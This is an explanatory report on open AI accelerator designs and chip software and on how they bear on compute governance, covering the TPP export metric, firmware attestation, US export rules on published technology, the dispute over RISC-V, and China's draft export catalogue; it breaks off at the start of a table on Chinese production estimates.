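# Open AI accelerators, open chip software and the governance of compute

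## AI accelerators, the forms of openness, and compute governance

An AI accelerator is a chip for the large matrix calculations that make up most of an AI model's computation. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers originally built GPUs to draw images, and researchers began to train neural networks on them in earnest around 2010. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones and laptops are also accelerators. Companies train leading AI models on tens of thousands of accelerators linked together in a data center.

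Companies, universities and standards bodies now publish parts of the design of AI accelerators and their software. Some publish a specification that anyone may follow, while others publish complete circuit designs or programs and let people change them.

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI through access to such chips ("compute" is the field's word for computing power). The United States restricts exports of powerful accelerators, and researchers have proposed chip registries, reports from cloud companies and reporting functions inside the chips. All of these need a control point, a place in the making or use of compute where someone can observe, refuse or set conditions. Designers have one if they can decline to license a design, and factories have one if they can turn down an order. Publishing the design removes the designer's control point, because anyone with a copy can use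 it without asking, but a factory can still turn down the order. How much openness matters for oversight therefore depends on which part of the accelerator is public and what its publisher permits.

### The layers of an accelerator

To multiply two matrices, an AI program calls a library, which is a collection of ready-made routines. The library contains a kernel, a small program that carries out one calculation on the accelerator. A compiler translates kernels into commands for that chip. The driver, which runs in the computer's operating system, passes the work to the accelerator and manages its memory. Firmware, the software stored with the chip, has already started the accelerator and controls basic functions such as power. The compute cores do the arithmetic. Links then carry the results to other accelerators, since a large model does not fit on one.

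Making the chip involves more layers. Designers choose an instruction set, the list of commands the processor can execute. They write chip source code, called RTL (register-transfer level), which describes the circuit in detail. Design tools turn this code into a manufacturing layout, and a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms, produces the chip.

People call a layer "open" for different reasons. RISC-V, an instruction set, is a free standard. Anyone may build a processor that follows it, but the specification contains no circuit design. Gemmini, an accelerator design from the University of California, Berkeley, is published as source code, so an engineer can download the circuit description, alter it and take it to a foundry. Ultra Ethernet, a specification for the networks between accelerators, comes from a consortium that companies can pay to join, and members have a say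 in the next version.

The right to change something and then run the changed version is harder to get. In 2022 NVIDIA, the largest designer of accelerators, published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, under licenses that let anyone modify it. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024*, a control processor on the GPU now performs functions that the driver used to handle and manages how the GPU is used. NVIDIA distributes that processor's firmware only in compiled form, with a digital signature that the chip checks. Someone who edits the published driver can change how the computer communicates with the GPU, but not what the firmware allows.

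| Layer | What "open" can mean | Example | Who can still refuse access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Free standard; open membership of the body that maintains it | RISC-V | For RISC-V, nobody can withhold the published text; for Intel's and Arm's instruction sets, the owner |
| Chip source code | Published source; right to change it and make chips from it | Gemmini; NVDLA, an accelerator core that NVIDIA published in 2017 | For a private design, the designer; for a published one, nobody |
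| Firmware | Published source; right to install a changed version | OpenTitan, a security chip with public firmware (NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed) | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Driver | Published source; right to change and run it | NVIDIA's Linux driver, in part | Nobody for the code; the chip maker for the firmware it needs |
| Compiler | Published source; right to add support for new chips | Triton, from OpenAI | Nobody for the code; a chip maker can withhold the technical details of its chip |
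| Libraries | Published source; right to change and run it | The mathematical libraries in AMD's ROCm | For closed libraries, the owner through its license |
| Links between chips | Free standard; open membership of the governing body | Ultra Ethernet | Makers of network cards and switches |
| Design tools | Published source; right to change and run it | OpenROAD, which turns chip source code into a layout | Vendors of commercial tools |
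| Fabrication | Published design kit, the technical rules for using a factory's process | SkyWater's kit for its 130-nanometer process | The foundry, its equipment suppliers and the governments that license them |

The last column is shortest for layers that consist of text. Nobody can take back a copy of Triton, but its holder still needs an accelerator to run it on. Fabrication is the opposite case, because a customer who uses SkyWater's public design kit must still persuade SkyWater to make the chip, on a process many generations behind the one used for current accelerators. The published cores are also modest. NVDLA is a component for running trained models in small devices, and Gemmini is a research tool that generates accelerators of various sizes. Anyone may manufacture them, but neither is a substitute for a data center GPU, so they provide little evidence so far of what would happen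 if a design of that class became public.

Governments can also act through foundries. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains a US rule in force since November 19, 2026. It requires foundries and packaging companies to get a license to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless the designer counts as "approved" or "authorized". The same requirement would apply whether the designer started from published source code or wrote all the code privately.

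### RISC-V inside accelerators

The RISC-V instruction set began at Berkeley, and RISC-V International, a Swiss nonprofit, now maintains it. The nonprofit has more than 4,000 members in 70 countries, according to *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. RISC-V appeals to chip designers partly because of its price. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, AMD licenses the instruction set for its general-purpose processors from Intel, and Apple licenses from Arm, while RISC-V is free to use.

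A chip that uses RISC-V can be wholly proprietary. The standard specifies the instructions a processor must execute, and each company designs its own circuit to execute them. CSIS points out that firms put their sensitive intellectual property into that circuit and need not share it with RISC-V International or its members. When members of the US Congress raised the possibility of restrictions, RISC-V International replied that it supplies no chip designs or cores and likened its standard to Ethernet and USB. The organization caused some of the confusion by describing RISC-V as "open source" before 2023, according to HotHardware's *RISC-V Issues Open Standards Warning As US Lawmakers Mull Restrictions*. It now calls RISC-V an open standard whose implementations may be open source or commercial.

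The clearest example is NVIDIA, which in 2016 began replacing Falcon, its own small control processor, with RISC-V cores that it designs in-house. Each of its chips now holds between 10 and 40 of these cores, and NVIDIA shipped more than a billion cores in 2024, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). RISC-V International has an interest in the standard's success, though the figures come from a talk by an NVIDIA vice president. NVIDIA has also added its own commands and features. It submitted one, a security feature called pointer masking, to the standard, and other members now use it. Other additions remain specific to NVIDIA.

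What these cores do matters more for governance than how many there are. A RISC-V core can occupy three positions:

- **Host processor.** It runs the operating system and the AI program and sends jobs to the accelerator. Gemmini pairs its matrix unit with a RISC-V core in this role. In most AI servers the host is a processor with Intel's or Arm's instruction set.
- **Control core.** It manages the accelerator from inside. NVIDIA's GPU System Processor is a 64-bit RISC-V core with access to everything in the GPU, including its memory. The driver sends it general commands, and it translates them into settings for individual circuits.
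- **Compute core.** It does the arithmetic of the AI model. NVIDIA's GPUs use no RISC-V here: their compute cores have a proprietary instruction set, as RISC-V International's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* (2024) notes.

NVIDIA's deep learning accelerator, a separate engine in some of its chips for running trained models, uses RISC-V cores for both control and computation. A small 32-bit RISC-V core controls the accelerator. A second RISC-V core, with a vector unit that handles 1,024 bits at a time, computes most of the neural network layers that do not involve matrix multiplication. According to RISC-V International, hardware outside the RISC-V processors handles matrix multiplication and convolution, which require the most computation.

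So the presence of RISC-V in an accelerator is weak evidence that its AI performance depends on an open standard. CSET and CSIS both observe that designers of specialized AI chips usually write their own instruction sets. If NVIDIA could no longer use RISC-V, it would have to replace its control cores, as it once replaced Falcon, but it could keep its matrix hardware unchanged. Losing RISC-V would do more harm to a startup that builds its compute cores around it.

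### What compute governance relies on

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gives the standard account of why anyone would govern AI through chips. It starts from the inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute, with human talent behind all three. Compute matters because developers have used more of it to get better models. The amount used to build notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023.

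On this account, overseers want three things from compute governance. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is building or running advanced AI. Cloud companies might report large training runs, for instance, or governments might keep an international register of chips. The second is allocation, which means influencing who gets compute and for what, as when a government subsidizes access for university researchers. The third is enforcement, which means being able to stop someone who breaks a rule. Proposals for enforcement include physical limits on how many chips can work together and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run starts.

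Whether any of this is feasible depends on four properties of compute.

*Detectability.* A large cluster of accelerators is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a high-capacity power connection. Sastry and colleagues give the example of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A standard machine with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. An owner could still put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of the building does not show which model is training there. Identifying the model requires the operator to monitor its customers' work and report on it, which raises privacy problems.

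Computing power is excludable. Whoever physically holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. Published data and algorithms are harder to restrict because copying them costs almost nothing and withdrawing the original does not withdraw the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

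Compute is *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips, and engineers can measure each chip's speed, memory capacity and bandwidth. Talent has no comparable unit of measurement.

*Supply chain concentration.* A few companies dominate several steps of chip production. In 2020 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometers and below, and Samsung had the rest. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on for its most advanced chips. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data center GPUs. These shares date from 2020 to 2023, and current figures are needed to support the argument.

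Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and they give no other input a "high" on any. The ratings are judgments, and some are debatable, but the contrast between compute and algorithms is hard to dispute. Chip source code, a compiler and an instruction set are information, and once public they are about as hard to withhold as a published algorithm. A finished accelerator is still a physical object that draws power and sits in a building, whatever the license on its design. Openness therefore seems to work mainly against supply chain concentration, and there mainly at the design step, where NVIDIA's position is strong, because it does not supply the lithography machines needed to make chips.

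Sastry and colleagues themselves set out several objections to compute governance that have nothing to do with openness. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Some narrow models may be dangerous and still need little compute. Running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, which makes small deployments much harder to find than large training runs. Strict controls also give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain, and they could concentrate power in whoever operates them. The coauthors disagree about which measures are desirable, but they advise governing only industrial-scale compute.

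### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

US export rules turn quantifiability into a number, total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the Bureau (BIS) is the agency that runs the Export Administration Regulations:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

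MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these operations. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the figure on a datasheet usually includes it already. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their values. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

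For the H100 in its most powerful version, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. An early datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains it: the figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips zeros in the matrix, and without it the speed is half. BIS counts only the speed on dense matrices, with nothing skipped. The calculation is then:

1,979 ÷ 2 ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

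989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The 8-bit figure gives the same result because the H100 does twice as many operations at half the bit length. At 64 bits, the listed 67 trillion operations give only about 4,300, which does not count because it is lower. Someone who overlooked the asterisk would get almost 31,700.

The error would have legal consequences. BIS sets its main threshold at 4,800 TPP, and the H100 exceeds it more than threefold. (A chip with 1,600 TPP also qualifies if it reaches 5.92 TPP per square millimeter of advanced silicon, so the rule covers small but dense chips.) Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency has reviewed applications to export chips from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has less than 21,000 TPP and less than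 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H100 is below the TPP limit, but the mistaken figure would put it well above. Regulators can also count the total TPP of a data center. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule applies to chips for data centers abroad that provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries.

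The formula does not take into account the instruction set or who owns the design. BIS names GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and reprogrammable chips among the products it covers, and a RISC-V accelerator with the H100's arithmetic speed would have the same TPP. Openness could still make TPP harder to determine, because BIS takes the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, and a small firm that builds from published source code may not have produced either. The agency's January 2026 policy provides another check by requiring an independent US laboratory to test a sample from each shipment to China before export. For foundries, the 2025 text added a cruder test, which estimates the number of transistors from the chip's area and manufacturing process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since narrowed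 the ways in which some designers' chips can escape the presumption of control.

TPP is a theoretical peak that leaves out memory, links and software quality. The January 2026 policy separately limits memory bandwidth, presumably because TPP leaves it out.

### Roots of trust and attestation

TPP describes a model of chip. An overseer may also want to know about one particular chip, for instance whether it is genuine and whether someone has tampered with its firmware. Engineers answer such questions with a root of trust, a small protected circuit that holds the chip's secret keys and checks the firmware before it runs. A typical design works as follows:

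1. At the factory, the maker gives each chip its own secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. With the public key an outsider can check the chip's signatures but cannot forge them. The maker also stores its own public key in the chip.
2. When the power comes on, the root of trust runs first. It uses the maker's public key to check the signature on the firmware. If the signature is wrong, the firmware does not start.
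3. The root of trust computes a fingerprint of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and stores it where later software cannot overwrite it.
4. Someone who wants to check the chip sends it a new random number. The chip returns this number with the fingerprint, and signs both with its secret key. The random number prevents a cheat from replaying an old answer.
5. The person checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of known firmware.

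The signed reply in step 4 is an attestation, which already has a use in cloud computing. NVIDIA sells the H100 with "confidential computing", a mode that isolates a customer's work from the rest of the machine. An attestation lets the customer confirm that the mode is on before sending any data.

An attestation covers only an accelerator's identity and firmware, not its location or owner, so a smuggled accelerator in working order can still produce a valid one. For an accelerator to report its location or owner, the maker would have to add a function that collects this information, and the root of trust would then protect that function from tampering. Attestation also depends on the secret key staying secret and the firmware having no serious flaws, since a signature on flawed firmware is still valid.

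A designer can publish the source code of a root of trust without revealing its keys, as with OpenTitan and the data center design Caliptra. For oversight, it matters more who controls the key in step 2. If only the maker can sign firmware, the accelerator's owner cannot remove a reporting function by installing an altered version, even with the complete source code. Some open designs let owners install their own key, which allows altered firmware to start. The fingerprint in step 3 still changes, so an overseer who requests an attestation can detect the alteration, provided the owner cannot access the chip's secret key.

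## What export law can reach once a chip design is published

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and "technology", which here means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. They can therefore apply to an accelerator's source code, a compiler, an engineer's notes on a circuit and the finished chip. Publication takes most such information out of the rules, but it does not change the status of the chip.

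### The exclusion for published technology

BIS's *Part 734* defines the scope of the regulations. Everything in the United States, and everything of US origin wherever it is, is "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. An item outside the EAR needs no license from BIS. Section 734.3 excludes published information and software, the results of fundamental research, the content of university catalog courses, and published patents.

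*§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, treats unclassified technology or software as published once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, as is handing it out at a conference open to the interested public or placing it in a public library. A publisher may charge for access, as long as anyone who wants a copy can buy one.

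The definition contains no performance test. If NVIDIA posted the complete source code of its most powerful GPU on a public website, the code would, on a plain reading, no longer be subject to the EAR, just like the published code of a student project. NVIDIA would not have to notify BIS or wait for an answer. Its lack of a commercial reason to publish the code is probably a better safeguard at present than anything in the regulation.

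The condition about further dissemination excludes some material that people loosely call open. A company that shows its chip source code to customers under a confidentiality agreement has not published it. A consortium that lets members read its drafts but not pass them on has not published them either, even if any company can pay to join.

University research has its own exclusion, which applies even before publication. Technology that arises from fundamental research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. A foreign student can therefore work on an unfinished accelerator design with American colleagues. The sponsor may check the paper for patentable ideas or for its own confidential information without ending the exclusion. But BIS regards the work as subject to the EAR again if the university decides to keep it proprietary. The exclusion also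 does not cover controlled material that a company supplies for the project, such as a foundry's confidential process data.

### Encryption code and firearm files

BIS makes two exceptions to the rule on publication, and the older one is for encryption software. The US government treated strong encryption as military technology into the 1990s, and the EAR still cover encryption source code in electronic form, though not in a printed book. Putting the electronic version where people abroad can download it counts as an export, unless the publisher takes precautions against unauthorized transfers.

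Publishers can still release encryption code freely once they meet the conditions of section 742.15(b). For years they had to email BIS and the National Security Agency to say where the code was. Since March 2021 they have had to do so only for non-standard cryptography. In open hardware, these conditions could affect a root of trust but not a matrix unit, because a root of trust depends on encryption and its public firmware may count as encryption software.

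The other exception covers files from which a machine can directly produce a firearm or its frame. BIS added this exception in 2020 and could in principle try to add one for chip layouts, which are a similar kind of file. The case for it would be weaker because making a chip from a layout requires a foundry, where governments can already act, while an individual can buy the printer or milling machine needed to make a gun. A ban on posting chip source code would also invite a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, that the First Amendment protects source code.

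### What the rules still cover

Unpublished know-how remains subject to the EAR, and sharing it inside the United States can count as an export. Under BIS's definition, anyone who releases unpublished technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Talking to someone or letting them read a screen can be a release. The deemed export rule does not cover compiled code. If a company would need a license to send an accelerator's source code to China, it needs one before it shows the code to a Chinese engineer who works in its California office on a visa.

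The *Entity List* names foreign companies and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Each entry states which items need a license. Huawei's entry covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary products that other Chinese buyers can get without a license. Published source code is not subject to the EAR, so Huawei can download Gemmini as easily as anyone else.

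Some export controls apply to people instead of items. BIS regulates what US persons do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and certain foreign military-intelligence bodies. Since October 2022 it has also required US persons to get a license before they support certain Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Publication offers less protection from these rules, so an American who helped a foreign military-intelligence agency adapt an accelerator core could break them even if every file involved were public.

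Standards work needed its own authorization because, after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies were unsure whether their engineers could discuss technical proposals at meetings that Huawei attended. The current text, from 2024, exempts such exchanges from the EAR on two conditions. The standard must be public or intended for publication. The technology must also be lightly controlled, which means that it is either EAR99, the residual category for items not on BIS's control list, or on the list for anti-terrorism reasons only. Some encryption and satellite technology also qualifies. A proposal for a new RISC-V instruction probably meets both conditions, but the detailed circuit of an accelerator above the performance threshold fails the second because BIS controls that technology for reasons beyond anti-terrorism.

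### One design, three transactions

Suppose that an engineer at a small company in Texas has written an accelerator core that contains no encryption.

1. **She posts the source code on a public website.** She needs no license. The code is now published, and anyone may download it, including companies on the Entity List.

2. **She emails an unpublished fix to a listed company in China.** The company has found that the core fails at high clock speeds and has asked her for help. She needs a license, because the fix is unpublished technology of US origin and (let us assume) the company's entry covers all items subject to the EAR. It makes no difference that the fix is useless without the public code.

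3. **Her company has a foundry in Taiwan make a chip from the core, for a data center in China.** The chip contains many copies of the core and reaches 6,000 TPP, above the main threshold of 4,800. Someone needs a license for the delivery, normally the foundry or whoever else exports the chip. The exclusion in section 734.3 is for information and software, and a chip is neither.

If the engineer had added the fix to the public code instead of emailing it, she would have needed no license, and the Chinese company could have copied it minutes later. A project that already works in public can therefore obey the rule easily, and the rule does little to keep its knowledge from anyone. The rule has more effect on help that nobody wants to publish. A company that turns a public core into a working product has to adapt it to one foundry's process and test it at length, and foundries keep the details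 of their processes confidential.

### Following the chip abroad

The chip in the example has never been in the United States. BIS claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The rule for advanced computing chips, in section 734.9(h), covers a chip above the threshold if the chip is the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as controlled American design software. It also covers the chip if the factory that made it, or a "major component" of that factory, is the direct product of specified US technology. BIS defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, so a single essential machine of this kind is enough.

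Openness can weaken only the route through design software. If a company used only published source code and published tools such as OpenROAD, the chip would not, on a plain reading, be a direct product of any technology "subject to the EAR". The factory route would still apply unless the foundry had replaced every essential machine that derives from specified US technology.

BIS also has authority over foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 25% by value, but 10% for a few embargoed countries. Published code should not count toward that share, because it is not subject to the EAR. The regulation states this explicitly for encryption source code that meets the extra conditions.

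Some foreign direct product rules have no performance threshold. One covers Huawei and other companies with the same designation on the Entity List. It applies to a foreign-made item, even an unfinished wafer, if the supplier knows that such a company has ordered it or will build it into its products. Another covers items for supercomputers in China. A cheap control chip with an open RISC-V core could need a license under either rule, even though its TPP is close to zero.

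Export restrictions also depend on who owns the buyer. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance on companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Mondaq's *总部在哪里，管制跟到哪里*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, these companies need a license for advanced chips even if they are registered elsewhere, and BIS reviews their applications with a presumption of denial. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 does not cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get a license for a chip in China than for the same chip in Malaysia.

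BIS has applied similar reasoning to chips that China designs for itself. In May 2025 it published guidance on General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to sell, buy, move, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated the rules in connection with it. The guidance named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D accelerators. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed such chips with US software or had them made on equipment derived from US technology, and probably without the necessary license. Anyone who uses one, in any country, therefore risks violating the rules. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated the rules, then reworded the announcement as a warning about risk. It also said it did not intend to pursue people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

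The guidance relies on a presumption about how Huawei made the chips, and BIS issued the guidance without a court examining that presumption. US officials can do little to enforce it inside China, but it is more likely to deter a cloud company in a third country that also wants to buy from NVIDIA. BIS's argument does not depend on whether Huawei's design is open or closed, so an accelerator built from published RISC-V cores in the same factory would carry the same risk.

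For a time, BIS extended this approach from chips to AI models. A January 2025 rule treated a data center full of controlled chips as a "plant" and the weights of certain advanced models trained there as its product. BIS had said it would not enforce the wider package that included this rule, and Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule, which deals mainly with remote access to chips, removed it. The November 2026 rule also replaced the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips with narrower ones, including new requirements for Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and several countries in Southeast Asia.

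### The dispute over RISC-V

The American and British governments can make Intel or Arm refuse a license to a Chinese chip designer, but they have no such power over RISC-V. Several members of Congress have asked the executive branch to respond.

In October 2023 Mike Gallagher, then the chairman of the House committee on China, called for a rule requiring Americans to get an export license before working with Chinese entities on RISC-V. The following month 18 lawmakers from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to ask how the administration would prevent China from dominating the technology. The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks.

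RISC-V International began in the United States and became a Swiss association in 2020. It said that members feared political disruption of their collaboration, and that the move was not a response to any one country or company and did not circumvent any existing restriction. Critics regard the move as a way of escaping US control. Its legal effect is smaller than either account suggests, because the US Export Administration Regulations apply to items and to people. An American engineer who contributes to RISC-V is a US person wherever the association is based.

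Senator Mark Warner stated the worry most fully in a letter of September 30, 2025 to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Warner (2025) acknowledged that BIS has historically read the EAR as not applying to most open source technology, and that RISC-V lowers the cost of entry for American chip designers. But he argued that China's leaders see open source as a way around technology controls. He wrote that Chinese firms, including Huawei and Phytium, which are both on the Entity List, hold nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board. He added that American companies helped bring this about by backing open standards to avoid paying license fees to other American or allied firms.

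Warner found the same pattern in three other organizations that have admitted leading Chinese firms: the consortium behind Ultra Ethernet; the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the framework many developers use to write AI models; and the Unified Acceleration Foundation, which develops open software intended to run on accelerators from different makers. He asked BIS to scrutinize such arrangements, write guidance for American companies that take part in them, and consider using its deemed export authority where listed Chinese firms hold governance roles.

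That authority would not achieve much under the current regulations. A deemed export is a release of technology or source code that is subject to the EAR, which excludes PyTorch's public code and comments in public discussions of it. Drafts that circulate only among Ultra Ethernet members are a better target, but the authorization for standards work covers them if they are lightly controlled and the consortium intends to publish the standard. That leaves private exchanges of more sensitive material, which BIS can already regulate. To go further, BIS would have to rewrite the exclusions or restrict the activities of US persons, as it has with their support for Chinese chip factories.

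Critics of a restriction also question whether it would help. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, broadly argue that Chinese companies already have the standard, so a ban on American participation would take away American companies' influence over it while depriving China of little. RISC-V International replied in 2023 that restrictions on open standards would split the market into incompatible products and make companies duplicate one another's work.

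The critics have the stronger argument about access, because a company can use the current version of RISC-V without a seat on the board. A seat gives it a say in the next version. An American withdrawal would also deprive members of useful contributions, such as the security feature that NVIDIA submitted. Warner's concern about influence is harder to dismiss, since a company that helps write a standard can steer it toward its own products. But a withdrawal would leave the Chinese members with more influence.

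Chinese designers seem to value freedom from licensors. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reports that architects at a Chinese GPU maker have moved almost all of their next generation to RISC-V because they fear losing their licenses, and keep Arm only as an option for customers abroad. The account is secondhand and does not name the company. If the company is typical, the threat to withhold Arm licenses has helped RISC-V in China, and each further threat would leave fewer Chinese companies dependent on those licenses.

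Calls for control continued into 2026. According to 鉅亨網, a retired US colonel urged Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to bring RISC-V under export control. But as of August 17, 2026, BIS's rules still excluded published technology, except for encryption software and firearm files. Neither the 2023 letters nor Warner's had changed that. Lawmakers have also pursued measures aimed at finished chips, including the Chip Security Act, which concerns locating chips after sale.

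### China's draft catalogue

China has begun to consider controls on exporting its own chip design technology. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, the draft would restrict design technologies for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips and for 3-dimensional flash memory. Exporters would need a license for these technologies. In a 2.5-dimensional chip, several pieces of silicon sit side by side on a shared base, and in a 3-dimensional chip they are stacked. Designers use both methods to bring memory close to the compute cores. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, places the chip design entries among those that mainly protect intellectual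 property rather than state security.

Like the American exclusion, the draft leaves out technology that has already entered the public domain through open source releases or academic papers. The commerce ministry told reporters, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that the proposal also does not cover products made with the listed technologies. Under these entries, a Chinese company could therefore sell a stacked AI chip abroad without a license but would need one to transfer the design, whereas US rules put more weight on the chip.

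For new open releases, unlike old ones, the ministry proposes "automatic licensing", under which the exporter files a report and may then proceed. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* lists other cases that would get the same treatment, including work on international standards and chip tape-outs abroad, in which a designer sends a finished layout to a foreign foundry. A Chinese company would therefore have to tell the government before publishing a restricted chip design, whereas an American company would have to do so only if the release contained certain kinds of encryption.

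The catalogue was still a draft on November 17, two days after the comment period ended, when the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal published *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The firm warned companies not to treat the proposed easing for open source as an exemption already in force. However, a temporary duty to register exports of the 40 technologies has applied since October 16 and covers transfers already under way on that date. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open source releases.

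The first reported cases involve AI models. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, citing a social media account of China's state broadcaster, reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. This happened within a week of the announcement, so registration did not delay them for long, but it gave the ministry a record of what they were about to publish while it could still object.

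## What supply data and case records show about the remaining limits on production

Turning published source code into a data center chip requires design software, a foundry with an advanced process, stacks of fast memory, and a packaging company that can join the memory to the compute cores. The United States has restricted China's access to each of these at some point since 2022, so China's experience is the best available evidence of how useful a chip design is without a factory that can make it.

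### Factories, lithography, memory and packaging

More recent market shares are just as lopsided as those Sastry and colleagues cited. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC at about 70% of worldwide foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025, Samsung at 7%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, at 5%. These figures cover all chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced processes is higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in the preamble to its January 2025 foundry rule that only a small number of foundries can make chips above its accelerator threshold.

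ASML, still the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, has never delivered one to China. SMIC makes 7-nanometer-class chips with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Business Standard (2026) recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that scientists in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory had a prototype modeled on ASML's. It reportedly produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The precision optics, which Western suppliers make for ASML, were among the main obstacles.

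High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the compute cores, which would otherwise wait for data. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix of South Korea shipped 62% of HBM in the second quarter of 2025, Micron of the United States 21% and Samsung 17%. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that US controls concentrated on processing units until BIS added HBM in December 2024. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is developing its own HBM.

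Packaging is less concentrated. BIS's first list of approved packaging and testing companies had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC. But far fewer of them can mount HBM and large compute dies on a shared base, and TSMC does most of this work for NVIDIA.

All these factories depend in turn on equipment makers, even after their machines are installed. Liu (2025) reports in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* that Washington decided to revoke the standing permission for TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to send American equipment to their plants in China. SK Hynix makes about 35% of its DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM stacks, in China. The Commerce Department said it would license the plants to keep operating but not to expand or upgrade. An analyst at the brokerage CLSA doubted that the plants could keep making memory in the longer term under these limits, because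 chipmaking machines need constant adjustment, maintenance and updates.

A published design saves its user a license fee and part of the engineering work, but the user must still secure foundry capacity, which is scarce even for the largest customers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that the orders would not divert foundry capacity from American buyers.

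### How many accelerators China makes

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes production figures for accelerators, so all available figures are estimates. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend accelerators that year. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans, reported in September 2025 that the company would make about 600,000 of its 910C model in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A much higher estimate of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 circulated in Washington that December. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to the commerce secretary quotes press reports that this estimate factored into the decision to allow H200 sales.

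| Year | Estimate | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
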